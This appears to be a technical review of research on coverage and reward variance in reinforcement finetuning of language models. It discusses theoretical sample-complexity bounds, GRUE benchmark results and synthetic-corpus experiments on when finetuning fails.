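Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find rare successes without that many samples.

Their goal is a high expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_{ref}$. The best possible model under this goal, $\pi^\star_\beta$, multiplies each output's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this ideal model raises the probability of any output:

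$$C_{cov} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

For a single prompt with a 0/1 reward, this works out as

$$C_{cov} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

In the story example with β = 0.05, the coefficient is almost exactly 10,000, or 1/p, the average number of samples per success. With β = 0.2 it is only 146, because the penalty is so strong that even the ideal model answers correctly just 1.5% of the time. A small coefficient can therefore mean either that the base model is good or that the target success rate is low.

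Foster and colleagues count two resources separately: outputs sampled from the model and outputs sent for scoring. Their theorem concerns any algorithm that learns about the model's outputs only by sampling them. For rewards that differ by at most 1, such an algorithm must either score a constant fraction of all possible outputs, or draw a number of samples at least of order

$$\min\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{cov}\}$$

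where d is the number of features that describe an output. In the proof there is a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm can sample from the base model about $C_{cov}$ times until the response turns up. Alternatively, it can try different parameter settings in the hope that one makes the response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with d.

The theorem assumes a linear softmax model, in which training changes only the weights on fixed features, and that some setting of the weights gives the ideal model. It is also a worst-case result. It shows that no algorithm can be fast on every problem with poor coverage, but a particular task may have structure that makes the good response easier to find. For instance, a hint in the prompt changes the distribution the samples come from.

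The same paper presents an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that can need few scores even when coverage is poor. It draws many outputs from the base model but requests a score for one only when its features differ enough from those of the outputs already scored. It then fits a reward model to the scores and uses it to choose among further base-model samples. The number of scores does not depend on $C_{cov}$, but the number of samples still does. This would help where people grade the outputs or a test takes hours. In the story example, checking an answer takes almost no compute compared with generating the samples, so the saving is small.

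Coverage of single tokens can be far better than coverage of whole outputs. If the ideal model doubles the probability of the right token at each of H steps, the token-level coefficient is 2 and the output-level coefficient is $2^H$. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm for which the amount of computation depends on the token-level coefficient. It works through an output step by step, returning to partial outputs it has already visited, and requires the stronger assumption that the ideal model is itself a linear softmax at every token.

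### Why average loss can hide poor coverage

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln \hat\pi(y|x)$ over the text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the success of later training depends on another quantity, the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)} \ge N\right]$$

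Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, π is a reference distribution such as the one that produced the training data, and μ is the distribution of prompts. The profile is the share of reference responses that are at least N times less probable under the model than under the reference, so lower is better. If the reference always gives one answer and the model gives it with probability 0.0001, that answer is 10,000 times less probable under the model. The model therefore covers it at N = 20,000 but not at N = 1,000.

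Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines how well best-of-N sampling works. This method draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, without any training. If the ratio for a good response is below N, the model writes that response at least 1/N times as often as the reference does, and a modest multiple of N samples will probably contain it. If the ratio is far above N, N samples will probably miss it. A good profile is therefore sufficient for best-of-N to work well, but it is necessary only in the worst case. A model can do well with a poor profile if it prefers a different correct answer from the one in the reference. Chen and colleagues don't establish the minimal conditions for reinforcement finetuning, as opposed to best-of-N.

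Cross-entropy predicts the profile poorly because it averages over the whole corpus. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus are reading-comprehension exercises with one correct answer each, and we compare two models by their average loss per document, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary documents (99%) | 50.00 | 49.93 |
| Probability of the correct answer in an exercise | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
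| Loss on exercises (1%) | 2.30 | 9.21 |
| Average loss | 49.52 | 49.52 |
| Groups of 16 with a correct answer | 81% | 0.16% |

Model B is 0.14% better on ordinary text, which fully compensates for being a thousand times less likely to answer an exercise. Reinforcement finetuning on the exercises would have many successes to reinforce in model A and almost none in model B.

Lower loss can accompany worse coverage. Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs and saw the KL divergence from the data fall steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. Malladi and colleagues found something similar on a graph task where each prompt had eight valid paths and finetuning rewarded only one of them. Standard SFT reached the lowest cross-entropy and the highest single-attempt accuracy, but three variants that stopped training on examples the model already fitted had clearly higher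 pass@8. Both studies used small models on artificial tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in large-scale pretraining.

The central theorem of Chen and colleagues is more encouraging, because it shows that a model needs fewer training examples to reach good coverage of new text than to reach a low cross-entropy loss on it. Even for a linear model with one parameter, the KL divergence of a whole output can grow in proportion to its length. But their bound on the coverage profile does not explicitly depend on length, and part of it shrinks as N grows.

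If a model gives a fraction ε of the n training responses probabilities at least N times too low, those responses lower its log-likelihood by roughly $\varepsilon n \ln N$ compared with the true distribution. A model chosen for having the highest likelihood therefore can't underestimate many responses this badly. Its probabilities can still be inexact, and over a long output many small errors add up to a large KL divergence, but best-of-N doesn't require exact probabilities.

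This theorem applies to the model that maximises the likelihood of the training data, and it assumes that the model class contains the true distribution. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which coverage gets worse with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence on length.

The theorem has a more serious limitation for rare tasks, because the coverage profile is an average over prompts. In the two-model example, the exercises add only 0.01 to model B's profile at N = 1,000 and nothing to model A's, so a developer who measured the profile over the whole corpus might overlook the difference. A bound of ε on the corpus-wide profile guarantees only that the profile is at most 100ε on a task that makes up 1% of the prompts, and it guarantees nothing about a task whose share is below ε.

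### Bounds for policy-gradient training

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, while in reinforcement finetuning the model changes as it learns. Two papers from 2026 directly bound the number of attempts that reinforcement finetuning needs.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study linear softmax models in which each prompt has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k. They assume that the correct tokens are separated from the wrong ones by a margin γ. For inputs whose correct response has probability at least α under the base model, a variant of policy gradient reaches error ε after scoring on the order of $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ outputs, up to logarithmic factors. The number of scored outputs needed to get started is thus proportional to 1/α, which matches the simple sampling argument.

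The number of attempts needed to reduce the error over all inputs depends on the base model's likelihood quantile. At level ε, this is the value $q$ such that the model's probability of a correct response exceeds $q$ on all but a fraction ε of inputs. Reducing the overall error below ε takes about $1/q$ attempts. If the base model is no better than random guessing, $q$ is $k^{-N}$, where $k$ is the number of possible tokens and $N$ is the response length, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the response. Matching lower bounds imply that, in the worst case, no other algorithm that learns only from the final reward does much better.

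If the checker rewards each correct token, the learner can resample one token until it is accepted and then move on to the next. For an answer of $N$ tokens, each with a one in $k$ chance of being correct, this takes about $Nk$ tries, compared with about $k^N$ when only a complete answer is rewarded. With ten tokens and a one in ten chance at each, that is about 100 tries instead of ten billion. However, the checker must be able to recognise a correct beginning, which is difficult in most tasks.

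They tested this on a synthetic task with 128-token responses and 32 clusters of inputs. For four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. Training with a reward for the complete response left these probabilities near zero after about four million attempts across the task, while training with token-level rewards improved them. They also estimated the likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B before and after post-training, using 64 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. On the hardest problems the estimate was zero for both models, which they interpreted as evidence that post-training had not extended the range of problems the base model could solve. But 64 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6% per attempt, and at that rate more than half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. The synthetic result is therefore much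 better evidence for the barrier than the Qwen result.

A model can start with good coverage and lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage as the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of an optimal response. In their single-prompt example, this number starts at 6 or less, so an optimal response is easy to sample at first. But the basic policy gradient needs exponentially many steps as the required accuracy increases. Early in training, the expected reward rises while the probability of the optimal response collapses and the gradient almost vanishes. This happens even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty towards the base model.

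The collapse can happen only when rewards give partial credit. With a 0/1 reward on one prompt, the expected reward equals p, so it can't rise while p falls. In the runs of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, GRPO's collapse into copying the input program may be an example of this risk. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest version of the model helps. For linear softmax models, the number of samples and steps needed then depends on the base model's coverage again.

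Training on finite groups of outputs with a 0/1 reward can also make a rare correct method less likely. Suppose a model solves a prompt 30% of the time, including 1% by an unusual method. Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a group has mixed rewards, and so changes the model, but has no example of the unusual method. This chance is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8 and 8% for groups of 256. Updates from such groups favour the common method, so the unusual one can lose probability even as overall accuracy rises. In their simulation with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000, medium-sized groups narrowed the range of actions the most. Training on easy prompts could therefore make success rarer on hard prompts that only the unusual method can solve.

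### Whether the bounds cover a mismatched task

These results combine prompts in different ways and rest on different assumptions about where the prompts come from. The table applies them to 100 prompts, 99 with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.000001. In this example, each prompt has one correct answer, the reference always gives that answer, and β is small enough to ignore.

| Measure | How it combines the prompts | Value in the example | Origin of the task's prompts |
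|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient (Foster and colleagues) | Takes the worst prompt | about 1,000,000 | Any distribution |
| Response coverage (Huang and colleagues) | Averages 1/p | about 10,000 | Any distribution |
| Coverage profile at N = 1,000 (Chen and colleagues) | Share that the model underweights | 0.01 | Same as in pretraining |
| Likelihood quantile at 2% error (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu) | Ignores the worst 2% | 0.5 | Same as in pretraining |

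Foster et al. and Huang et al. take the base model as given and assume nothing about how its pretraining text relates to the task. Their results therefore apply to tasks unlike that text, but they don't identify which tasks have poor coverage.

Chen and colleagues connect coverage to the training data, but their assumptions rule out much of the mismatch. They assume that prompts come from the same distribution before and after pretraining, and that the data contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability. They note that the bound could allow for different prompts if it included a factor for the distance between the two distributions. For a task whose format hardly occurs in the corpus, that factor could be so large that the bound is useless.

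Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu derive their barrier for pretrained models by assuming that pretraining examples, finetuning prompts and test inputs all come from one distribution. In their setting, the model has a negligible chance of success on some inputs only because the pretraining data was limited. A mismatch between the distributions would presumably produce more such inputs, but their theorems do not cover that case.

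No theorem here predicts p, the probability that a sampled output is rewarded, from a comparison of the task with the pretraining corpus, so one has to measure it by sampling the base model on the task's own prompts. If p is 0.0001, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Splitting the same number of samples across 1,000 similar prompts, with 30 for each, gives an estimate of the average p but doesn't show how unevenly the successes are spread across prompts.

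## The first benchmark evidence, from small pretrained models

Razin and colleagues took measurements of this kind in the same 2023 paper as their theorem. For each dataset, they chose 5,000 training inputs, sampled ten outputs per input from the pretrained model, and estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each input. They then finetuned the model and checked which inputs' rewards had improved.

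### Seven text-generation tasks

The tasks came from GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on text generation. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRUE with results for two models that are tiny by today's standards, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million). Razin and colleagues used the same models and mostly the same settings. They trained the models with PPO and, separately, with SFT on each dataset's reference outputs.

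For six of the datasets, the reward measures how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a classifier scores how positive the output is. All these rewards can give partial credit to an imperfect output. The table gives the average reward on the training inputs over five runs.

| Dataset | Task | Before finetuning | After reinforcement finetuning | After SFT |
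|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a story | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | Describe a table in one sentence | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | Write a sentence that uses given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news article | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 | Translate a text | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | Reply in a conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
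| IMDB | Continue a film review positively | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Many inputs in NarrativeQA, ToTTo and, to a lesser extent, CommonGen had low rewards that hardly varied. Reinforcement finetuning fell furthest short of SFT on these three datasets. It achieved none of SFT's improvement in reward on NarrativeQA, 26% of it on ToTTo and 35% on CommonGen, compared with 63% on CNN/Daily Mail and more than 100% on IWSLT and IMDB. (DailyDialog has no comparable percentage because SFT slightly lowered the reward there.) If the seven datasets were ranked at random, these three would come last one time in 35.

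Reinforcement finetuning did not raise the average reward on NarrativeQA at all, which closely matches the expectation that it would be ineffective. On ToTTo it quadrupled the reward but left it far below the level that SFT reached, so it is better described as slow there.

On NarrativeQA, the pretrained model often continued the story instead of answering the question. Every continuation that shares no words with the reference answer scores 0, so even a reward that gives partial credit can fail to distinguish between the model's outputs. On IMDB and DailyDialog, by contrast, the task is to continue the text.

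### Which inputs improved

If a small reward standard deviation slows learning on an input, average reward should change more on inputs that start with a larger one. Razin and colleagues tested this by correlating each input's initial standard deviation with the absolute change in its average reward. The correlation was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo for reinforcement finetuning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 for SFT, so the initial standard deviation mattered much less when the training supplied the answers.

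On IMDB the correlation was 0.72 for both methods. Most inputs with a small standard deviation already had a high reward, so neither method could change them much. This was partly because the training inputs were the openings of positive reviews, which the model tended to continue positively. Its initial reward was 0.831 on the training inputs and 0.498 on the test inputs. IMDB is therefore a less useful contrast than it first appears.

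The correlations are also a poor guide to how badly a dataset is affected. CommonGen, one of the three affected datasets, had a correlation of only 0.18 for reinforcement finetuning, while the translation dataset had 0.51 without any shortfall in training reward. A low average also limits the standard deviation. If a score between 0 and 1 averages 0.01, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.1. Inputs with a small standard deviation are therefore often the ones on which the model does worst, and the correlations don't separate small standard deviation from poor performance.

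Ten samples per input is also a small number. An output that the model writes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten, so some inputs that seemed to have no variation probably had some. This error is more likely to weaken the correlations than to create them.

Razin and colleagues also compared whole datasets, measuring how common the problem was by the 10th percentile of the initial standard deviation. The lower this percentile, the worse reinforcement finetuning did relative to SFT, though they had only seven datasets to compare. The pattern was similar at the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles, and when they replaced PPO with NLPO, a variant that excludes improbable tokens during sampling.

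### Other differences between the datasets

Razin and colleagues judged from the form of NarrativeQA and ToTTo that both tasks differed markedly from the pretraining text. This is reasonable, since few documents consist of a question joined to a story, or of a table followed by a one-sentence description. But the researchers did not search the pretraining corpora for similar text or calculate how improbable the inputs were under the model, so one can't tell from these results how much mismatch it takes to cause trouble.

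The datasets also differ in their reward functions, typical answer length and the model used, which was GPT-2 for the two continuation tasks and T5-base for the other five. Google trained the original T5 models on labelled examples of translation, summarisation and question answering as well as web pages, which may be why translation and summarisation caused less trouble. This training also means that NarrativeQA was not an entirely new kind of task for T5-base, though its layout may have been new.

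Ramamurthy and colleagues had already listed NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen as the datasets that need SFT before reinforcement learning, but they emphasised a different cause. Their version of PPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they argued that this penalty pushes training towards nonsense when the starting model is bad at the task. On CommonGen and ToTTo, their models learned to repeat parts of the input. Razin and colleagues adopted the default settings, so the penalty may also have contributed to their results.

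Short training is another possible cause. GRUE's default for ToTTo is 256,000 PPO steps, and Ramamurthy and colleagues define a step as the choice of one token. With outputs of up to 50 tokens, a run could include as few as about 5,000 outputs, whereas SFT went through the training set four times. A longer run might have narrowed the gap on ToTTo, where the reward was at least rising.

### Classifiers trained with exact gradients

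The GRUE results also don't show whether the true gradients were small or PPO estimated them badly from too few samples. Razin and colleagues therefore turned to classifiers. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a program can look up every label's reward and calculate the gradient without sampling.

They used three combinations of model and data:

- a small fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST
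- ResNet18, an image classifier, on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR10
- BERT-mini, a small language model, on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, here on a scale of six values

In pretraining, each image had five labels that counted as correct, four of them chosen at random, and each pair of sentences had three. The network learned to divide its probability roughly evenly among these labels. In finetuning, only one label per input was correct and earned a reward of 1, while every other label earned −1. For 90% of the inputs, the correct label was one of those from pretraining, so it started with a probability of about a fifth for images or a third for sentence pairs. For the other 10%, pretraining had taught the network to avoid the correct label, so nearly all the probability started on labels that earned −1, and the reward standard deviation was small.

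Reinforcement finetuning easily reached a high reward on the 90%, but not on the other 10%, even after 5,000 passes over the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum on both groups. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and plain gradient descent did even worse than Adam. By the formula for 0/1 rewards, the weight on the useful direction becomes 1,600 times smaller when p falls from 0.2 to 0.0001.

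In another version, a wrong label earned 0.5 instead of −1. The inputs with a small reward standard deviation then started with a fairly high average reward, but reinforcement finetuning still improved them only slowly. This supports the claim that the lack of variation in reward causes the slowness, whatever the average reward. However, the change also reduced the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong label from 2 to 0.5, which makes the gradient four times smaller and could also slow learning.

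These experiments are the best causal evidence in the paper. The model, algorithm and dataset were the same for both groups of inputs, and the main difference was whether the correct label started with a reasonable probability. The gradients were exact, so sampling was not a factor. Lin and Ie's later runs with q = 0 suggested the same effect in a language model.

However, the experiments probably exaggerate how stuck a language model would be. The finetuning labels were random, so the network had to memorise each one, and learning one image's label helped little with the next. When thousands of inputs need the same change of format, a language model could learn the change on easier inputs and apply it to harder ones.

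### Adjustments that did not help

Razin and colleagues next tried raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature, and adding an entropy bonus, all common adjustments to reinforcement finetuning. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes improbable tokens more likely. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The table gives the average training reward on NarrativeQA over three runs.

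| Training on NarrativeQA | Reward |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times the default | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 instead of 0 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT first, then reinforcement finetuning | 0.537 |

Every run without SFT finished below 0.110, the pretrained model's initial score. The adjustments also failed on the other two affected datasets, where even the best of them scored lower than the default settings (0.065 compared with 0.095 on ToTTo, and 0.147 compared with 0.164 on CommonGen). The two highest learning rates reduced the reward on ToTTo to zero.

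Neither a higher learning rate nor Adam changes each input's share of the update. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus makes the outputs more varied, but Razin and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to help because a language model has so many possible outputs. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.01. The whole answer then has a probability of one in ten billion. Even if a higher temperature tripled each token's probability, the answer would come up only about once in 40 million samples, and the rest of the added variety would be mostly gibberish.

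The study tried only three values of each setting, changing one setting at a time. It is good evidence that simple tuning does not solve the problem on these datasets, but it gives no evidence about larger changes, such as using a different training objective or helping the model with part of the answer.

### A small amount of supervised finetuning

Most of the 0.537 in the last row of the table came from SFT, which reached 0.493 on its own. Reinforcement finetuning added only about 0.04. A more informative experiment tested how much of the SFT phase was necessary by reducing it.

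After a short SFT phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement finetuning brought the model to a reward of about 0.52, or 96% of what it reached with a full SFT phase. Before reinforcement finetuning, the model with the short phase had scored noticeably lower than the one with the full phase, so reinforcement finetuning closed most of the gap. The short phase had also considerably reduced the number of inputs with a near-zero standard deviation, as one would expect if such inputs had been holding training back.

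The model probably learned from a hundredth of the examples to answer the question instead of continuing the text, since so few examples could hardly have taught it the answers to questions about all the other stories. If so, it had difficulty with NarrativeQA largely because the format was unfamiliar, not because it lacked knowledge.

SFT also changes the target of the KL penalty, not just the spread of rewards. In the GRUE setup, the penalty keeps the model close to the one reinforcement finetuning starts from. After SFT, that model can already do the task, which Ramamurthy and colleagues considered critical on such datasets. One could separate the two effects by starting from the SFT model but keeping the penalty towards the original model, or by removing the penalty. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of SFT's benefit comes from larger gradients.

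Razin and colleagues also estimate that reinforcement finetuning raised the reward on NarrativeQA 5 to 18 times as much when it followed an initial SFT phase. This ratio is hard to interpret because the reward hardly changed without SFT.

### Tests on larger models

Razin and colleagues named the small size of their models and the lack of rewards learned from human feedback as limitations. Their published code, *ml rlgrad*, lets users repeat the measurements on another model by changing one setting, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for larger pretrained models. The NarrativeQA result would probably be quite different with current base models, which have seen far more question-and-answer text and can often pick up a format from the prompt.

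*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, is the closest later test. It varied the reward while starting from the same language model. In the main experiments, the researchers took Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, after SFT on instructions and trained it against several reward models, networks that score outputs in place of human judges. They put all the rewards on the same scale and used a larger, separate reward model to represent true human preferences.

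The variance of the reward under the initial model predicted progress very well. After one pass over the prompts, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the "true" reward. These figures rest on only a few reward models, so their exact values mean little. One reward ranked all outputs in the correct order but gave them nearly equal scores. The model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards that separated the outputs more clearly.

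The GRUE results contain a possible earlier example of this effect. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained T5-base on ToTTo with different rewards and evaluated all the models with SacreBLEU, a measure based on matching phrases. Training on SacreBLEU gave a score of 0.086, while training on METEOR, which gives more credit for partial matches, gave 0.144. METEOR may have distinguished better between poor outputs. But Razin and colleagues later obtained 0.144 by training on SacreBLEU, so the difference could come from details of the setup.

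The 2025 paper also extends the theory. The original theorem bounds the gradient at one moment, which leaves open the possibility that a tiny gradient grows quickly once training begins. The new theorem rules this out for low reward variance, because the higher derivatives of the objective are then small too. It shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order

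$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the initial model and the average is over all the training prompts. If the average variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Since the bound depends on the average over prompts, it has little to say about a few low-variance prompts in a varied dataset.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026), a more recent paper on GRPO, cites the same obstacle as a reason to train on prompts of intermediate difficulty. Like DAPO's filtering, this avoids prompts on which the model almost never succeeds.

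None of this later work repeats the test of mismatch between the task and the pretraining text. In the 2025 experiments, every language model had already been through SFT or instruction tuning, and the researchers varied the reward but kept the task the same. Their results make it more credible that low reward variation slows training in models with billions of parameters. Among these studies, the only evidence that unfamiliar text causes the low variation is still a comparison across seven datasets and two small models.

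## Models trained from scratch on known corpora

Razin and colleagues could judge how far a task differed from the pretraining text only by the task's form. Several later groups removed this uncertainty by assembling the whole pretraining corpus and training small models on it from scratch. They can make a skill rarer in the corpus, keep everything else the same, and repeat the reinforcement finetuning. If the finetuning now fails, the rarity is the cause. These experiments are less realistic, because the largest of the models have about a billion parameters and most of the corpora contain little besides mathematics, puzzles or chess.

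### Familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar story

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. A program generates a graph of quantities, each computed from others by elementary arithmetic, and then words it as a story about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The same graph can become a zoo problem or a school problem, which changes the wording but not the mathematics. Solutions have to define every intermediate quantity, and a solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

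One experiment tested reinforcement finetuning on problems with unfamiliar wording. Researchers pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only 2, varying the share of school problems in the corpus. They then finetuned the models with GRPO on about 200,000 problems with 2 to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the corpus, the reward did not rise during finetuning, and the model's skill with long zoo problems did not transfer to school problems. At 1%, the model learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations. In the successful runs, pass@128 rose by up to 60 percentage points.

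The model could already work through 20 operations in a zoo story, so it could do the arithmetic and write a long solution. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence than the seven GRUE datasets do that unfamiliar text can itself make reinforcement finetuning fail. However, it does not completely separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from that of missing knowledge. The problems leave some relations unstated, such as which kinds of school count towards a city's total, and a model that has never read a school problem has had no chance to learn them.

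The 1% figure is not a general threshold. The researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and in another experiment 0.1% was enough. In that experiment, the school problems in the corpus had 2 to 20 operations, like the zoo problems, and finetuning on zoo problems alone improved the model on school problems. The two corpora with 0.1% school problems each contained about 10 million tokens of them, but finetuning succeeded with one and failed with the other. This is probably because a model that has seen some long school problems sometimes solves a new long one, while a model that has seen only short ones almost never does. If so, the share of related text matters only because it affects how often the model succeeds before finetuning.

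The share of finetuning problems in the rare setting also matters. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in the finetuning data for a model whose pretraining data contained 1% short school problems. At 0% or 1%, the model improved little on school problems and the reward stayed flat. At 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little. Even finetuning only on school problems did not reduce the model's performance on zoo problems.

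### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

In another set of runs, the stories were equally common and only the difficulty varied. The corpus contained problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems in this range and some with 11 to 14 operations, which the researchers call the edge of its competence. It solved almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then finetuned copies of the model on four ranges of difficulty.

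| Operations in the finetuning problems | Base model's success within 128 attempts | Reward during finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Almost always | Levelled off early |
| 9–12 | Between the rows above and below | Rose clearly |
| 11–14 | Sometimes | Rose clearly |
| 17–20 | Almost never | Levelled off early |

Finetuning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the finetuning data did not include. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations gave the model too few successes to learn from, so training on easier problems was a better way to improve on the hard ones. This agrees with the earlier estimate that almost all the early progress on a difficult input can come from easier inputs that need the same change.

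On problems within the pretraining range, finetuning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether finetuning raises pass@k for large k. The studies that found no gain had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while those that found large gains had used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one artificial domain.

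The researchers also varied how many of the harder problems in the 2–10 operation range the corpus contained, while always finetuning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Including more of the harder problems in the corpus made the final model better in every case. Finetuning helped most when they made up 20% of the corpus, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added less when the corpus contained many of them, because the base model was already good. The reward hardly rose when the corpus contained almost none.

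### Mid-training on the same budget

If the base model is too weak for reinforcement finetuning, one can first train it on solved examples. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of mid-training with reinforcement finetuning at equal computing cost. For each token of an output, reinforcement finetuning has to generate it, score it under the reference model for the KL penalty, and update the parameters. Together this takes about 10 arithmetic operations per parameter, while next-token training takes 6. The equivalent number of mid-training tokens is therefore

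$$T_{RL} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each, and L the length of a problem and its solution in tokens. With 102,400 problems, 6 attempts and a length of 2,048, this comes to about 2.1 billion tokens.

Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement finetuning gave the best pass@1 on these problems. Reversing these shares worked better for problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these harder problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement finetuning alone by 10.8 points.

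The advantage partly disappeared with more compute. When the budget was equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement finetuning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hard problems, although combining it with mid-training still gave the highest pass@1. Mid-training seems to have saved time here without adding anything that reinforcement finetuning could not eventually reach. This is unsurprising, because the base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations. The comparison would probably look different for school problems when the pretraining corpus contained none, since reinforcement finetuning made no progress in that case.

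Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on the harder problems by another 4 to 5 points. This test also used finetuning problems that the model sometimes solved, so it doesn't show whether rewarding steps would help a run that starts with no successes.

### A puzzle with a known chance of success

The school experiment shows that exposure matters, but it doesn't show how many successes a run needs. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues investigated this in a simple text game where the chance of success can be calculated exactly. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and the player has two tools, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a few games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the same reply, "nothing", so a player whose key has failed can't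 be sure whether to try it again.

If locks change in 5% of games, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\cdot 0.2^k}$$

The probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice when this probability exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

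The corpus consisted of 9 million games by scripted players, and the main models had 10.7 million parameters. Some of the games came from a player who switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The rest came from a "late" player who never switched before the fourth failure, too late to win the games used for finetuning. The researchers varied the mixture so that the corpus showed a switch in anywhere from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures. The words, tools and rules of the game stayed the same. The experiment therefore concerns a rarely shown behaviour and a strong contrary habit rather than unfamiliar text.

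The researchers did 210 standard finetuning runs, one for each combination of seven levels of rarity, ten base models per level, and three group sizes (4, 16 or 64 attempts). Each run consisted of 102,400 attempts. They tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool, and counted a run as having taken off if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points for most of the pairs.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for either all nine pairs or none. It learned none in 138 runs, all nine in 53, and only some in 19. When the corpus showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs succeeded. At about 1 in 115 decisions, 10 of 30 did, and at 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 did. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during finetuning, yet its probability of trying it rose by 93 points. The model had evidently learned a general habit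 of changing tools after repeated failures. The researchers suggest that all the pairs share one mechanism inside the network, but they did not look for it.

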